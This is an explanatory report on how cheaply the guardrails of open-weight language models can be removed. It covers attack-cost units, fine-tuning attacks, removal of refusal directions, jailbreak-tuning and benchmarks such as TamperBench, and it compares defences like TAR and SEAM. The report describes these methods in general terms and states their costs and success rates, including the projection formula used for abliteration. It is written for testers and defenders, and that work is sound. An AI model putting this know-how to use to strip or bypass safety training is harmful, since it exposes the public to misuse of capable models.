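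An open-weight model has no key to withhold, so its guardrail can protect only by making its own removal laborious.

Henderson, Mitchell and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Destructing Models*, made this the explicit aim of training. They wanted a released model to be so hard to adapt to a harmful task that an attacker "would rather start from scratch". They separated two kinds of cost, each measured against an untrained model of the same design:

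data advantage = best performance on the harmful task after adapting the released model on n examples − best performance after adapting the untrained model on n examples

compute saved = computation needed to reach a given performance from the untrained model − computation needed from the released model

"Best" here covers every way of adapting the model that the attacker has the resources to try. The defender aims to reduce both quantities to zero for harmful tasks while keeping the model useful for other tasks.

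Henderson and colleagues trained a very small language model to identify people's professions from short biographies and to resist being adapted to identify their gender. Each simulated attacker got 50 attempts to find good training settings. Even so, the protected model learned to identify gender about as poorly as an untrained one, however many examples it was given. They measured only the data advantage and left compute for later work. They also warned against overconfidence in the method and expected attackers to find ways around some of these defences.

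For a large model, requiring guardrail removal to cost as much as training from scratch is a very demanding standard. Leading models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, while removing GLM-5.3's guardrails reportedly costs about $1,200. A defence that made removal a thousand times more expensive would raise that to about $1.2 million, and an attacker would still spend far less by using the released model than by developing one.

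### Units of effort

Researchers have measured attacks in several units. In their 2026 survey of open problems, Casper and colleagues list this variety as one of the obstacles to good tests.

| Unit | What it counts | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Examples | Items in the attacker's training set | An item may be a sentence or a long document, and the attacker can reuse it |
| Gradient steps | Corrections to the weights | One step may use a single example or thousands |
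| Tokens | Text the model processes during the attack | The same text costs more to process on a larger model |
| Arithmetic operations | Multiplications and additions | The count ignores memory limits and the attacker's own time |
| Money | Hardware rental, sometimes data and wages | Prices change, and many reports leave out failed attempts |
| Skill | The expertise the attacker needs | It has no natural scale, and a new tool can make it unnecessary |
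| Scarce data | Material that is hard to find or produce | It stops being scarce once someone shares it |

Measuring resistance to attack in different units can create a false contrast. Casper and colleagues write that research on defences often reports resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of *examples*, while tests by outsiders found that the best defences resist several hundred *steps*. *TamperBench* repeats the comparison but gives both figures in steps. At 16 examples per step, 300 steps use 4,800 examples, which is already in the thousands. Outsiders have broken defences that their builders thought strong, but the size of the gap between the builders' results and the outsiders' depends on how many examples each test used per step.

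The skill an attack requires is the hardest of these to measure and has probably fallen fastest. In NPR's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (May 2026), Noam Schwartz, head of the AI security company Alice, says that removing guardrails used to be a job for a senior data scientist, but that anyone with internet access and a laptop costing about $400 can now do it.

Scarce data matters to an attacker mainly when data filtering has kept the knowledge out of a model. Casper and colleagues consider it unclear whether finding the missing text is a serious obstacle.

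### Converting an attack into money

Arithmetic operations are the best common unit for attacks that involve computation. Ehghaghi and colleagues point out that the same attack can take very different amounts of time on different hardware, while its number of operations stays the same. Anyone can convert that number into hours, energy or dollars for specific hardware.

When a model reads a token, each weight takes part in about one multiplication and one addition, so the forward pass takes two operations per weight. Computing the gradient takes about twice as many again. Fine-tuning therefore takes roughly

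operations = 6 × number of weights × number of tokens

For a model with 7 billion weights and an attack that uses 300 million tokens, this is

6 × 7,000,000,000 × 300,000,000 ≈ 1.3 × 10^19 operations

A modern GPU, the kind of chip developers use to train AI models, can sustain perhaps 4 × 10^14 operations a second on this work. At that rate, the attack would take about 31,500 seconds, or just under nine hours. If the GPU rents for $3 an hour, the attack would cost about $26.

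This attack is very large by the standards of the field. It uses 300 million tokens, roughly the text of 2,500 books, and finding or writing that much specialised material could cost far more than the computing. Casper and colleagues also point out that even when a model withstands thousands of fine-tuning steps, the attack may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. They doubt that anyone yet knows how to make models resistant enough to create a meaningful barrier.

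The conversion also helps in judging a defence meant to multiply the attacker's work. *Locking Pretrained Weights via Deep Low-Rank Residual Distillation* (2026) describes a way of altering a model so that fine-tuning it takes at least 6.4 times as many operations as fine-tuning the original to the same quality. Part of the increase comes from using 8 operations per weight and token instead of 6. The claim is unusually clear because it gives a unit and a factor. If the full factor applied to the attack above, the price would rise from $26 to about $170, which is a real improvement but would deter almost nobody with a serious reason to attack.

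### Summarising a whole attack in one score

A single cost depends on where the tester sets the harmfulness threshold, so some researchers prefer a score that covers the whole course of an attack. Dahlgren and Muhamed (2026), in *TAMPERTEST*, propose the tamper resistance integral. They fine-tune a model for 500 steps to recover hazardous knowledge and test it every 100 steps. Safety is the share of hazardous-biology questions that the model gets wrong, and capability is its average accuracy on three general tests. At each step t,

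score(t) = safety(t) × capability(t)

The integral is the area under the curve of these scores. The values in the paper's results table appear to be averages, calculated by dividing that area by the length of the attack.

Two hypothetical models both start with safety 0.7 and capability 0.6, for a score of 0.42. During a 500-step attack, each model's safety drops suddenly to 0.3, which lowers its score to 0.18. If the first model's safety drops at step 400, its average score is (400 × 0.42 + 100 × 0.18) ÷ 500 = 0.37. If the second model's safety drops at step 50, its average is 0.20. Testing only at the beginning and end of the attack would give both models the same result.

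Microsoft's Phi-3-Mini scored highest of the eleven models, at 0.358. A version of Llama 3 8B protected by latent adversarial training, which attacks a model's activations during training, scored 0.321. TAR scored lowest, at 0.145 (0.161 in the paper's text), because it had lost most of its general ability.

A model that was always weak in biology scores well on safety without any guardrail, because it gets many of the questions wrong. This may help explain why models with no special defence did better than some defended ones. The undefended Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.316, only 0.005 below the version with latent adversarial training. Dahlgren and Muhamed used 100 questions per test, which leaves a margin of error of up to about 10 percentage points on each accuracy, so the 0.005 difference could easily be due to chance.

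The integral also measures something different from attack cost. It reflects the model's average behavior over the course of the attack, but an attacker keeps only the final model. The 500 steps are also a small attack. Even if every example were as long as the tests allow, they would cover about 8 million tokens. For a model with 8 billion weights, that takes about a quarter of an hour of GPU time, which costs less than a dollar at $3 an hour.

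For prompt attacks, Ehghaghi and colleagues developed a measure closer to attack cost. For each number of attempts, they calculate the share of harmful requests on which the attack has succeeded and the average number of operations it has used so far. Plotting one against the other gives a risk-compute curve, from which they read off the point where the attack first succeeds on half the requests. If it doesn't reach half within ten attempts, they record the cost as infinite.

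The table gives the compute, in trillions of operations, that three attacks on ten models needed to succeed on half the requests in a standard set. One attack used gradients to choose the words of a prompt, one had another language model rewrite the prompt, and one applied ready-made templates.

| Model | Gradient search | Rewriting | Templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion weights | 20 | 15.5 | 8.2 |
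| Qwen2.5, 7 billion weights | 400 | 39 | 23 |
| Tulu 3 SFT, 8 billion weights | Not reached | Not reached | 52 |

The smallest figure in each row is the best estimate of that model's attack cost. Gradient search cost 20 times more on the larger Qwen model than on the smaller one, but the estimated attack cost rose only 2.8-fold. A tester who ran only the first two attacks on Tulu 3 would have reported that no attack reached the threshold. A plain success rate would have hidden nearly all of the difference between the two Qwen models, since templates eventually worked on 99% of requests for the smaller one and 94% for the larger.

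A second summary, average efficiency, measures how much risk an attacker gains per unit of computation. It can distinguish between attacks that don't reach the halfway mark. On Tulu 3, neither rewriting nor gradient search reached that mark, but rewriting was seven times as efficient.

Ehghaghi and colleagues did not test weight edits, but the same curve would work for them, with gradient steps in place of attempts. For each attack, the tester would plot the harmfulness score against the operations used, then find the fewest operations any attack needs to cross the threshold without breaching the utility limit.

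### What removal has cost since 2023

In 2023, Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish removed the refusal training from Llama 2-Chat models with up to 70 billion parameters for less than $200 per model. In *Badllama 3*, Volkov (2024) did the same to Llama 3 on a single GPU, taking one minute for the 8-billion-parameter model and 30 minutes for the 70-billion-parameter model. At $3 an hour, that is about 5 cents and $1.50. For models of similar size, the price seems to have fallen about a hundredfold, though the comparison is rough because the $200 was a ceiling and the two studies used different tests.

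In October 2026, Vonk put the cost of attacking GLM-5.3 at about $1,200. The number of operations needed grows with the number of weights, so this figure does not mean that guardrails have become stronger. GLM-5.3 is also far more capable than either Llama, and $1,200 is cheap for someone who wants a model that can build cyberattacks.

### One person pays and the rest download

Most people who use a model without guardrails did not remove the guardrails themselves, so they never incur the attack cost. Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* that Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 models in July 2026 that were tagged as having had their safety features removed. In May, NPR counted over 6,000 models altered by one popular method, compared with about 600 in 2024. Tags do not show how well the removal worked, and many of the files may be variants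 of the same few models, but a person who wants an altered model can usually find one that already exists.

If one person spends $1,200 and a thousand people download the result, the cost averages $1.20 per download, and the downloaders pay none of it. A price that ordinary criminals cannot afford therefore gives no protection once a better-funded person has paid it and shared the model.

The person paying for an attack may have no interest in crime, so a calculation based on what a harmful answer is worth to a criminal will leave some attackers out. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who develops a tool for removing guardrails, told NPR that guardrails let a very small set of companies decide what is acceptable. Others want unrestricted models for security research or for simulating terrorist attacks.

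Platforms can restore a little of the attack cost by removing altered models. Stokel-Walker reports that in early October Hugging Face took down a version of GLM-5.3 that its maker had advertised for offensive cyber use, though other altered versions remained. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, told him that determined criminals could remove safeguards themselves, but that this is quite different from offering such models to everyone.

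### Comparing the cost with the attacker's alternatives

An attacker will not pay $5,000 to alter one model if an equally capable one will help for nothing. The protection a guardrail gives society is therefore limited by the cheapest alternative:

effective barrier = the smaller of the model's attack cost and the cost of getting equally useful help elsewhere

Henderson and colleagues noted this problem when discussing restricted access to models. Attackers can use an equally capable model instead if one is openly available.

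In 2026 such alternatives exist. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive-cyber or dual-use biology tasks that the non-profit SaferAI gave it. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found that the model's safeguards allow it to help develop cyber exploits. GLM-5.2's attack cost for those tasks is close to zero because nobody has to alter it. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) puts its running cost at roughly half that of comparable American models. Its successor, GLM-5.3, refuses some requests, but Fasano and colleagues got past its safeguards with simple techniques.

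An attacker may also be able to get the information from public sources. An article from the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point defines uplift as the difference between what a person could assemble from public sources and what the model gives them. By that standard, a confident but wrong answer provides no uplift, and neither does a correct one that anyone could find with a search engine. A tester who counts either kind of answer as a success will report an attack cost for output that an attacker doesn't need.

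Developers still need guardrails when weaker models are available. Those alternatives matter less for a model that can do something no other open model can, because its attack cost is the main barrier to misuse of that ability until a rival catches up. That period may be short, but defenders can use it to fix the weaknesses that the new ability would exploit. A developer should therefore compare its model's attack cost with the alternatives for each ability at the time of release.

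### Whether to publish a low figure

Publishing a low attack cost could help attackers by showing them the easiest target and encouraging people who had assumed they couldn't carry out an attack. A software company that learns of a flaw can usually send its customers a fix before the details are published. The developer of an open-weight model can't fix the copies people already have, so delaying publication for 90 days would not make those copies any safer.

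A figure such as "$90, by fine-tuning" contains no training data or instructions. Attackers already know that guardrails can be removed, and they have access to thousands of models with the guardrails already gone. The people who lack cost figures are mostly those deciding whether to release, host, buy or regulate a model. Without published costs, they have to rely on the developer's own description of the model's safeguards.

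The objection is strongest when a model has a rare and dangerous ability, its weights are already public, its attack cost is unexpectedly low, and no altered copies are circulating yet. A tester then has good reason to tell the developer, the hosting platforms and the government first, and to withhold the figure for a time. In most other cases, the benefits of publication seem greater. The tester can publish the attack cost, its unit, the thresholds and the general kind of edit, but leave out the data and settings that would let someone repeat the attack. The decision is easier before release, because the developer can still respond to a low attack cost by strengthening the guardrail or keeping the weights private.

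## Choosing which kinds of tampering to test

Testers can measure the resources an attack needs only for the attacks they try, so they have to choose those attacks well. They can sort the possible changes to a model into a few families and run at least one strong attack from each family that matters for their decision.

### Six families of tampering

| Family | What changes | What a success reveals |
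|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on harmful examples | The weights, in whatever way makes compliant answers more likely | Someone with suitable examples can get harmful help from the model |
| Fine-tuning on harmless data | The weights, as a side effect of learning something else | Honest users may weaken the guardrail without noticing |
| Removing a refusal direction | One component of the activations, or the weights that produce it | The model already had the knowledge, and refusal depended on that component |
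| Pruning and low-rank changes | A few weights, or a simple correction to a table of weights | A small change to the weights is enough to break refusal |
| Disturbing the activations | The activations while the model runs, with the weights unchanged | The ability is present, and the attacker needs no training to reach it |
| Compression and merging | Much of the model, to shrink it or combine it with another | Ordinary engineering can weaken the guardrail |

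Fine-tuning on harmful examples is the most flexible family of tampering, because it can both weaken refusals and teach new knowledge. *TamperBench* covers nine kinds of tampering and found that one form of this fine-tuning was typically the most severe. The flexibility also makes a successful attack harder to interpret, because the model may have already had the knowledge or learned it from the examples.

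Removing a refusal direction says more about the original model, because the edit adds no information. A reader can picture an activation as an arrow in a space with thousands of dimensions. If x is an activation and r is the refusal direction, drawn as an arrow of length 1, the edit replaces x with

x − (x · r) r

where x · r is how far x extends along r. Suppose an activation has just two numbers, (3, 4), and the refusal direction is (0, 1). The activation extends 4 units in that direction, so the edit leaves (3, 0). A tester can make this change while the model runs or build it into the weights. If the altered model then answers a harmful request correctly and in detail, it must have had the knowledge all along.

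If the altered model complies but answers badly, the refusals were blocking little capability. Young (2026), in *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?*, cites an experiment in which removing a direction raised a model's unsafe compliance from 10% to 47%, but its score on a security task only from 0.46 to 0.50. ("Abliteration" is a nickname for removing refusals by editing the weights without fine-tuning.) A tester who gets this result should also try fine-tuning the model on expert material, to learn whether an attacker could add the missing skill.

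Some kinds of tampering matter even when nobody intends harm. Businesses fine-tune open-weight models on their own data, shrink them to run on cheaper hardware and merge them with other models. *What Breaks and What Comes Back* (2026) reports that removing whole layers from small models cut their refusal rate on unsafe prompts from 66–97% to 29–51%. Further training can repair a shrunken model, but it restores the guardrail only if the training covers safety. A model repaired without any safety text refused 50% of unsafe prompts, compared with 97% for the original.

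The method of compression also affects safety. *Mechanistically Interpreting Compression in Vision-Language Models* (2026) compares pruning with quantization, which stores each weight with fewer digits, in models that handle both images and text. Quantization preserved refusals better than pruning, which caused a sharp change in safety once it removed between 30% and 50% of the weights. Some of the compressed models' answers were incoherent, and a tester should count those separately because they are neither refusals nor helpful answers.

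Merging usually means averaging the weights of two related models. If one model has had little refusal training, averaging may undo part of the other model's refusal training. Testers should therefore include merging if they expect users to do it.

### Why refusals are cheap to remove

Refusal training leaves a model's knowledge in place, and it also seems to depend on a fragile link between recognising a harmful request and declining it. Some of the best evidence comes from fine-tuning that weakened refusals by accident. In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned eight chat models on harmless data to produce 138 variants. Compliance with harmful requests rose by at least 10 percentage points in 84 of them. General instruction-following examples caused most of the increase, while maths problems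 and medical exam questions usually had little effect. In the worst case, compliance rose from 24% to 92%.

These models might have stopped recognising harmful requests, or they might have recognised them and answered anyway. To find out, Cao and colleagues trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads activations, to tell harmful requests from harmless ones in each original model. They then applied the same probe, unchanged, to the fine-tuned variants and calculated

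retention = gap between harmful and harmless scores after fine-tuning ÷ gap before fine-tuning

with each gap measured relative to the spread of the scores. At the last token of the request, retention stayed between 0.97 and 1.13 in all 138 variants, including the one that complied with 92% of harmful requests. At the last position before the answer, where the model computes its first word, median retention was 0.38 in the variants with weakened refusals and 0.87 in the others. The information that a request was harmful was still there, but it had less influence on the activations that start the answer. A probe shows only what information the activations carry, so this result alone does not prove that the weaker signal caused the compliance.

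Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, tested the cause more directly. Fine-tuning safety-trained models on only 100 harmless examples raised the rate of harmful answers to as much as 85.7%, while accuracy on science questions fell by only about 10%. When they swapped activations between a model that still refused and its fine-tuned copy, the final layer had the most influence over whether the model refused or complied. A few safety examples were enough to restore refusals, which suggests the fine-tuning had not destroyed the model's understanding of harm.

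Guo and colleagues also measured how sensitive the model's outputs were to small changes in its weights. Among the 64 strongest directions of change, one accounted for an average of 49% of the sensitivity for refusals and 27% for science questions. After harmless fine-tuning, the peak sensitivity in part of the last layer rose 11-fold for refusals and 1.2-fold for science questions. Refusals therefore depend more heavily on a few directions, and a small change in one of these can undo the refusals. Randomly chosen harmless examples did about as much damage as examples chosen for conflicting with safety training, so a business cannot protect a guardrail just by screening its data for the worst examples.

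Other research suggests that safety behaviour depends on a small share of a model's weights. Young cites a finding that safety-critical weights make up about 3% of a model, and *Faithfulness to Refusal* (2026) describes work where intervening on about 5% of neurons (single numbers in an activation) restored most safety behaviour. Young also cites research on preference training, which teaches a model to favour some answers over others. The training taught a model to bypass its ability to produce toxic text but did not remove that ability.

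However, researchers have not found a separate part of the model that handles safety. *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?* (2026) tested whether searches using different datasets find the same "safety region", and concluded that such regions cannot be consistently identified. *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct* (2025) found that helpful and harmful fine-tuning change the weights in strongly overlapping directions. In the vision-language study, a heavily pruned model refused 32.5% of the time after 30 supposedly safety-critical components were removed, compared with 32.6% after random components were removed.

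These results are compatible, because a small change can break a behaviour that depends on many parts. But they mean a developer can't claim that freezing or guarding a supposed safety region will protect the guardrail. A tester should also compare any targeted edit with a random edit of the same size before concluding that the target was special.

### One refusal direction or several

The idea that refusal depends on a single direction comes from a 2024 study by Arditi and colleagues. According to Young, they found that removing one direction suppressed refusals in 13 chat models and that adding it made the models refuse. If refusal depended only on this direction, a defender would need to protect just one component, and a tester would need to run just one edit.

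Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, used gradients to search for other directions that control refusal. In every model they tested, they found cones with up to five dimensions, which are regions of the activation space where any direction could serve as a refusal direction. They also found several independent directions, meaning that removing one did not change how strongly another appeared in the activations. In one small model, removing four or more of these together produced more harmful answers than removing the standard direction. *SOM Directions are Better than One* (2025) also describes refusal as involving several directions, though the ones it identifies are closely aligned.

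The directions may have more to do with how a model refuses than with whether it does. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) calculated a direction for each of 11 sets of requests that a model might decline, including dangerous requests, incomplete ones and ones beyond the model's abilities. The similarity between two directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. Adding any of them increased refusals by about the same amount, and the choice of direction mainly affected the style of the refusal. With the safety direction removed, the models still declined roughly 30% to 50% of the requests unrelated to safety.

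Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026), in *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, measured how many directions are needed to control refusal reliably. In two models, with 3 billion and 8 billion weights, a single direction was enough to turn safety refusals on or off, and adding more helped little. Several different directions worked about equally well. But when the model was instructed to refuse everything, even five directions did not give reliable control.

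An attacker may therefore need to remove only one direction, even though many exist. If removing one direction fails, a tester should try other directions and other kinds of edit before concluding that the guardrail resists tampering.

### Defences that resist one family and fail against another

Like TAR, SEAM is a defence designed to withstand harmful fine-tuning. It trains a model so that such fine-tuning damages the model's general ability. Kuo, Smith and Yadav tested both defences in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* by removing refusal directions from protected versions of Llama-3.1-8B. They made 96 versions of the edit and counted an attack on a request as successful if any of the edited models gave a harmful answer. On BeaverTails, a set of harmful requests, the harmful-answer rate rose from 2% to 73% for SEAM and from 5% to 26% for TAR. Without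 either defence, it rose from 13% to 85%.

SEAM therefore gave little protection against an edit that involves no fine-tuning. TAR did better, but again with a large loss of general ability. Before any attack, it scored 47% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, compared with 68% for the undefended model.

These rates depend heavily on how many of the 96 edits the attacker may try.

| Edits tried | SEAM, harmful answers | TAR, harmful answers |
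|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | 5% |
| 1, chosen at random | 4% | 5% |
| 20, chosen at random | 39% | 19% |
| 1, chosen for its success on other requests | 58% | 6% |
| 20, chosen for their success on other requests | 72% | 21% |
| All 96 | 73% | 26% |

By the best estimate, a single altered SEAM model gives harmful answers to 58% of the requests, and no single altered model reached 73%. The 58% figure fits the definition of attack cost, which concerns one altered model. With TAR, one well-chosen edit barely raised the rate above that of the untouched model. But an attacker with the weights can keep many altered versions and send each request to all of them, so the 96-edit figure also describes a real threat. A report should give both figures and state how many edits the attacker needs.

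Repeated attempts helped less than they would have if they were independent. At 4% per attempt, 20 independent attempts would succeed on 1 − 0.96^20, or 56%, of requests, but the measured rate for SEAM was 39%. Different edits tend to fail on the same requests, so a tester can't calculate the success rate of a long search from that of a single attempt.

The TAR figures are also less certain than the SEAM ones. In another experiment, with a different grading model and a separate set of BeaverTails requests, Kuo and colleagues found that direction removal reached 83% against TAR and 98% against SEAM. For a third set of requests, they report TAR's rate under the full search as 33% in one place and 77% in another. SEAM fails across these measurements, but how well TAR resists direction removal remains unclear.

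Conversely, a model defended only against direction removal can remain vulnerable to fine-tuning. Kuo and colleagues trained a model to stay safe after direction removal, which cut that attack's success rate from 99% to 65% in the experiment with the different grader. Fine-tuning attacks still succeeded about 77% of the time, the same as without the defence. Combining this training with TAR brought the rates down to 67% for direction removal and 43% for fine-tuning, so a defence that covers both families can do better, though neither rate is low.

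Attackers can also combine methods, and a tester who runs each method separately would miss the combined effect. On a 3-billion-parameter model protected by SEAM, removing a direction produced harmful answers to 41% of requests. When the testers also wrote the first few words of each answer for the model, the rate rose to 80%.

### Whether newer and larger models resist better

Most of these experiments used models with 8 billion weights or fewer, and larger models might spread their refusals more widely. In *How Fragile Is Safety Alignment at Frontier Scale?*, Shi, Chen and Shen (2026) removed a single refusal direction from GLM-5.3-Flash, a Z.ai model with about 320 billion weights. The refusal rate fell by 41 to 89 percentage points on seven sets of harmful requests. When they removed a random direction instead, the refusal rate on one of those sets fell only from 99.3% to 98.7%.

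Shi and colleagues detected no loss of ability on four general tests, though a drop of up to 3.7 points on one of them would be within their margin of error. They work for Continuum AI, whose OrcaRouter project had already published the edited model, so they had an interest in showing that it still worked well.

The edited model still refused some harmful requests, but the rate varied by topic. On one set of requests, it refused 62% of those about violence, 50% of those about sexual content and 48% of those about hate and harassment, but only 15% of those about illegal goods. On another set, it refused none of the 31 requests about cybercrime. Twelve edits aimed at the resistant topics reduced refusals there to between 20% and 47%. A tester should therefore report results by topic, because an average can hide a complete loss of protection against the misuse that most worries a developer.

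Editing three groups of weights together reduced refusals by 78 points, while editing each group alone reduced them by 4, 2 and 15 points. An edit that misses some of the relevant weights can therefore run without errors but change very little, and a tester could wrongly conclude that the guardrail is strong.

Newer models might also resist better because developers have improved their safety training. Weidmann, who developed a guardrail-removal tool, has reported that removing a direction works well on older models but often fails on the latest ones. Young tested this claim on five pairs of older and newer models, using 972 harmful requests that were not used in the search for edits. One class of edits removed one or more refusal directions. The other, Weidmann's own method, adjusts the weights until the model's internal response to harmful requests resembles its response to harmless ones,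 without assuming any particular direction.

The table gives the newer model's refusal rate minus the older model's, in percentage points. A positive number means the newer model refused more often.

| Older and newer model | Before any edit | After removing directions (average) | After Weidmann's method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B and Qwen3.8-27B | +13 | +11 | +34 |
| Gemma-2-27B and Gemma-4-31B | +1 | +5 | −26 |
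| OLMo-2-32B and Olmo-3.1-32B | +1 | +37 | −3 |
| Mistral-Small-2409 and Mistral-Small-3.2 | +18 | −1 | −1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3.5-4B | +16 | +17 | +14 |

The newer models were not consistently more resistant. Olmo-3.1 kept many more refusals than its predecessor when Young removed directions, but not under Weidmann's method. The newer Mistral model refused more than its predecessor before editing, but lost that whole advantage under both methods. Gemma-4 shows most clearly how much the choice of edit matters. After one version of direction removal, it still refused 90% of requests, about as many as before, so a tester who tried only that edit would have called the guardrail very strong. After Weidmann's method, it refused only 0.6%.

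Much of the variation may be due to chance. The search for a good edit has a random element, and when Young repeated it on the two smallest models, the refusal rates changed by a median of 9 points and by as much as 25. The 14-point difference between those two models under Weidmann's method disappeared. The large increase for Olmo-3.1 is the only one that stood out from this noise under both of Young's statistical models.

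The results also depended on the source of the requests. After direction removal, the newer Gemma model refused slightly more on average than the older one, entirely because of 200 requests for malicious code that Young had compiled. Its refusal rate was 49 points higher on those requests but 7 points lower on the public sets.

The apparent resistance of some newer models may reflect a limited search. Young gave every edit the same number of trials and limited how far it could change the model's ordinary behaviour. For Qwen3.8-27B, the best edit within those limits left 14% of requests refused, while a version someone else had already published refused 1.4%, with little loss of ability. Low refusal rates also somewhat overstate the harm, because a second classifier judged only about 75% of the non-refusals harmful.

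Young advises auditors to use at least one edit that removes directions and one that does not rely on them, and to repeat each search at least twice. A search took a median of 18 minutes on one GPU for direction removal and 81 minutes for Weidmann's method. At $3 an hour, two searches of each kind would cost about $10, excluding evaluation of the results. At that price, a developer has little excuse for claiming tamper resistance after testing only one family of edits. Testers still need to add harmful fine-tuning, which Young did not study, and the harmless changes they expect users to make.

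## Running the search and scoring the result

*TamperBench* is a useful example of a complete evaluation because it tests harmful fine-tuning and harmless changes with the same procedure. The testers specify what the attacker can do, score the unmodified model, and search for the most damaging version of each attack. They then discard altered models that have lost too much ability and report both the worst case and the average. The evaluation covered 21 open-weight models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters.

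### Setting the threat and the baseline

TamperBench assumes an attacker who has the model's weights, can change them freely, and wants the model to comply with harmful requests while remaining competent. Its procedure also covers developers who accidentally weaken a guardrail while adapting a model for legitimate uses.

Eight of the nine attacks fine-tune the model. Two of them train on harmless text, one with full fine-tuning and one with LoRA, to imitate the honest developer. Two more apply the same methods to harmful examples, and another uses harmful examples in French, because damage to a guardrail in one language can spread to others. The remaining three are forms of jailbreak-tuning, which trains a model to comply when a request is worded in a particular way. The ninth, the embedding attack, leaves the weights unchanged and adds optimised lists of numbers to the model's input. None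 of the nine removes a refusal direction, so a tester who wants to cover that kind of attack has to add one.

Testers need to score the model before attacking it because baseline harmfulness varies widely between models. Mistral-7B-Instruct scored 0.64 for harmfulness before any tampering and 0.90 under the best attack. A reader who saw only the second score would think the attack caused harmful answers that the model already gave without it.

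### How many trials to run

Even a standard fine-tuning attack can vary in the size and number of its gradient steps and in its training algorithm, as Casper and colleagues note. Some combinations may hardly affect refusals and others may ruin the model, so a tester who tries only one learns little about what a persistent attacker could do.

TamperBench runs 40 trials for each model and each fine-tuning attack. Each trial fine-tunes a fresh copy of the model with a different combination of settings and scores the result, and an optimisation program uses the scores so far to choose the next combination. Testing 21 models against eight attacks takes 6,720 fine-tuning runs. The embedding attack takes seven to eight times as long as a fine-tuning attack, so the testers ran it with one fixed group of settings. It did comparatively little damage to the models with 7 or 8 billion weights, but the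 testers also searched its settings much less than those of the other attacks.

Suppose that a share p of all possible trials would succeed, and that the tester picks n of them at random. Then

chance of finding at least one success = 1 − (1 − p)^n

| Trials | If 1 in 20 would succeed | If 1 in 100 would succeed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 1% |
| 10 | 40% | 10% |
| 40 | 87% | 33% |
| 100 | 99% | 63% |

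A tester who runs 40 trials will probably find an attack that works one time in twenty, but will probably miss one that works one time in a hundred. A tester who stops after ten trials has a 60% chance of missing even the one-in-twenty attack and reporting that the guardrail held.

The formula assumes random trials, and a search that uses earlier results to choose later trials should usually do better. However, TamperBench's optimisation program optimises only for harmfulness, and the testers apply the utility limit afterwards, so many of its 40 trials may use settings that leave the model useless. Testers should report how many trials stayed within the limit, because a 40-trial search is weaker than it looks if only five trials give usable results.

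More trials also can't make up for a narrow range of options. In a separate experiment with 70 trials per version of an attack, the best harmfulness score on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was about 0.63. Allowing other training algorithms did not raise that score, but giving the attacker more harmful examples increased it to about 0.7.

Picking the highest of 40 scores tends to overstate the result slightly, since that score may be partly due to luck. Testers can correct for this by repeating the winning attack and scoring it on requests not used in the search.

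TamperBench records how harmful a model becomes within a fixed number of trials, not its attack cost. Testers could get both figures from the same trials by recording the computation each trial used and scoring the model at regular points during each attack, as Dahlgren and Muhamed do. They should report the price of both the winning run and the whole search. If each run costs $2, a 40-trial search costs $80, but someone who copies the winning settings pays only $2.

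### Why broken models do not count

TamperBench counts an altered model only if it keeps at least 90% of its original score on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam with ten options per question. Qwen3-8B originally got 59% of the questions right, so an altered version has to get at least 53%. When the testers dropped this limit and chose the full fine-tuning trial with the highest harmfulness score, the model's accuracy fell to 18%, not far above the 10% expected from guessing. A model that has lost most of its knowledge is unlikely to give an attacker much help, despite its high harmfulness score.

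The 10% limit is a judgement, and some attackers would accept a larger loss. Raising the limit to 20% increased the harmfulness scores further, especially for Qwen3-0.6B and Qwen3-4B. A report is more useful if it gives results at two or three limits, so that readers can choose the one that fits the attacker they have in mind.

A trial close to the limit can also wrongly pass or fail by chance. The testers used 560 questions, which gives a margin of error of about 4 percentage points for a model that gets 59% right, and the limit allows that model to lose only about 6 points. Using the same questions before and after the attack makes the measured difference more precise but does not remove this risk.

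To check whether one exam can represent general ability, the testers compared several tests on 48 combinations of model and attack. The MMLU-Pro score fell by at least 10% in 28 of these combinations. In 79% to 89% of those cases, scores on tests of instruction following, conversation, maths and coding also fell by at least 10%. But changes in MMLU-Pro scores were unrelated to changes on LAB-Bench, a test of biology research skills, so someone worried about biological weapons should add a biology test to the utility limit.

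### Results on 21 models

Every model, including five with added defences, reached a worst-case harmfulness score above 0.74 while staying within the utility limit. The undefended models with 7 or 8 billion weights had worst-case scores between 0.86 and 0.90 and averaged between 0.82 and 0.85 over the malicious attacks, so an attacker who picked one of these attacks without knowing which was best would usually do almost as well.

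One form of jailbreak-tuning was the strongest attack on 14 of the 21 models, with a mean score of 0.84. Full fine-tuning on harmful examples averaged 0.82, and LoRA, which takes less compute, averaged 0.81. Fine-tuning on harmless examples did much less damage. Llama-3-8B-Instruct averaged 0.35 after the attacks that used harmless examples and 0.85 after the malicious ones.

The worst case matters more than the average for a release decision, because attackers can share the method that works best. The average also depends on which attacks the testers include. Adding a weak attack would lower the average without making any model safer, so averages are comparable only between tests that use the same attacks.

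The testers also tried two larger models, with 30 trials for each attack. The LoRA attack on them used only 64 harmful examples.

| Attack | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| LoRA on harmful examples | Qwen3-8B: 0.81 | Qwen3-32B: 0.86 |
| LoRA on harmful examples | Llama-3-8B-Instruct: 0.83 | Llama-3-70B-Instruct: 0.93 |
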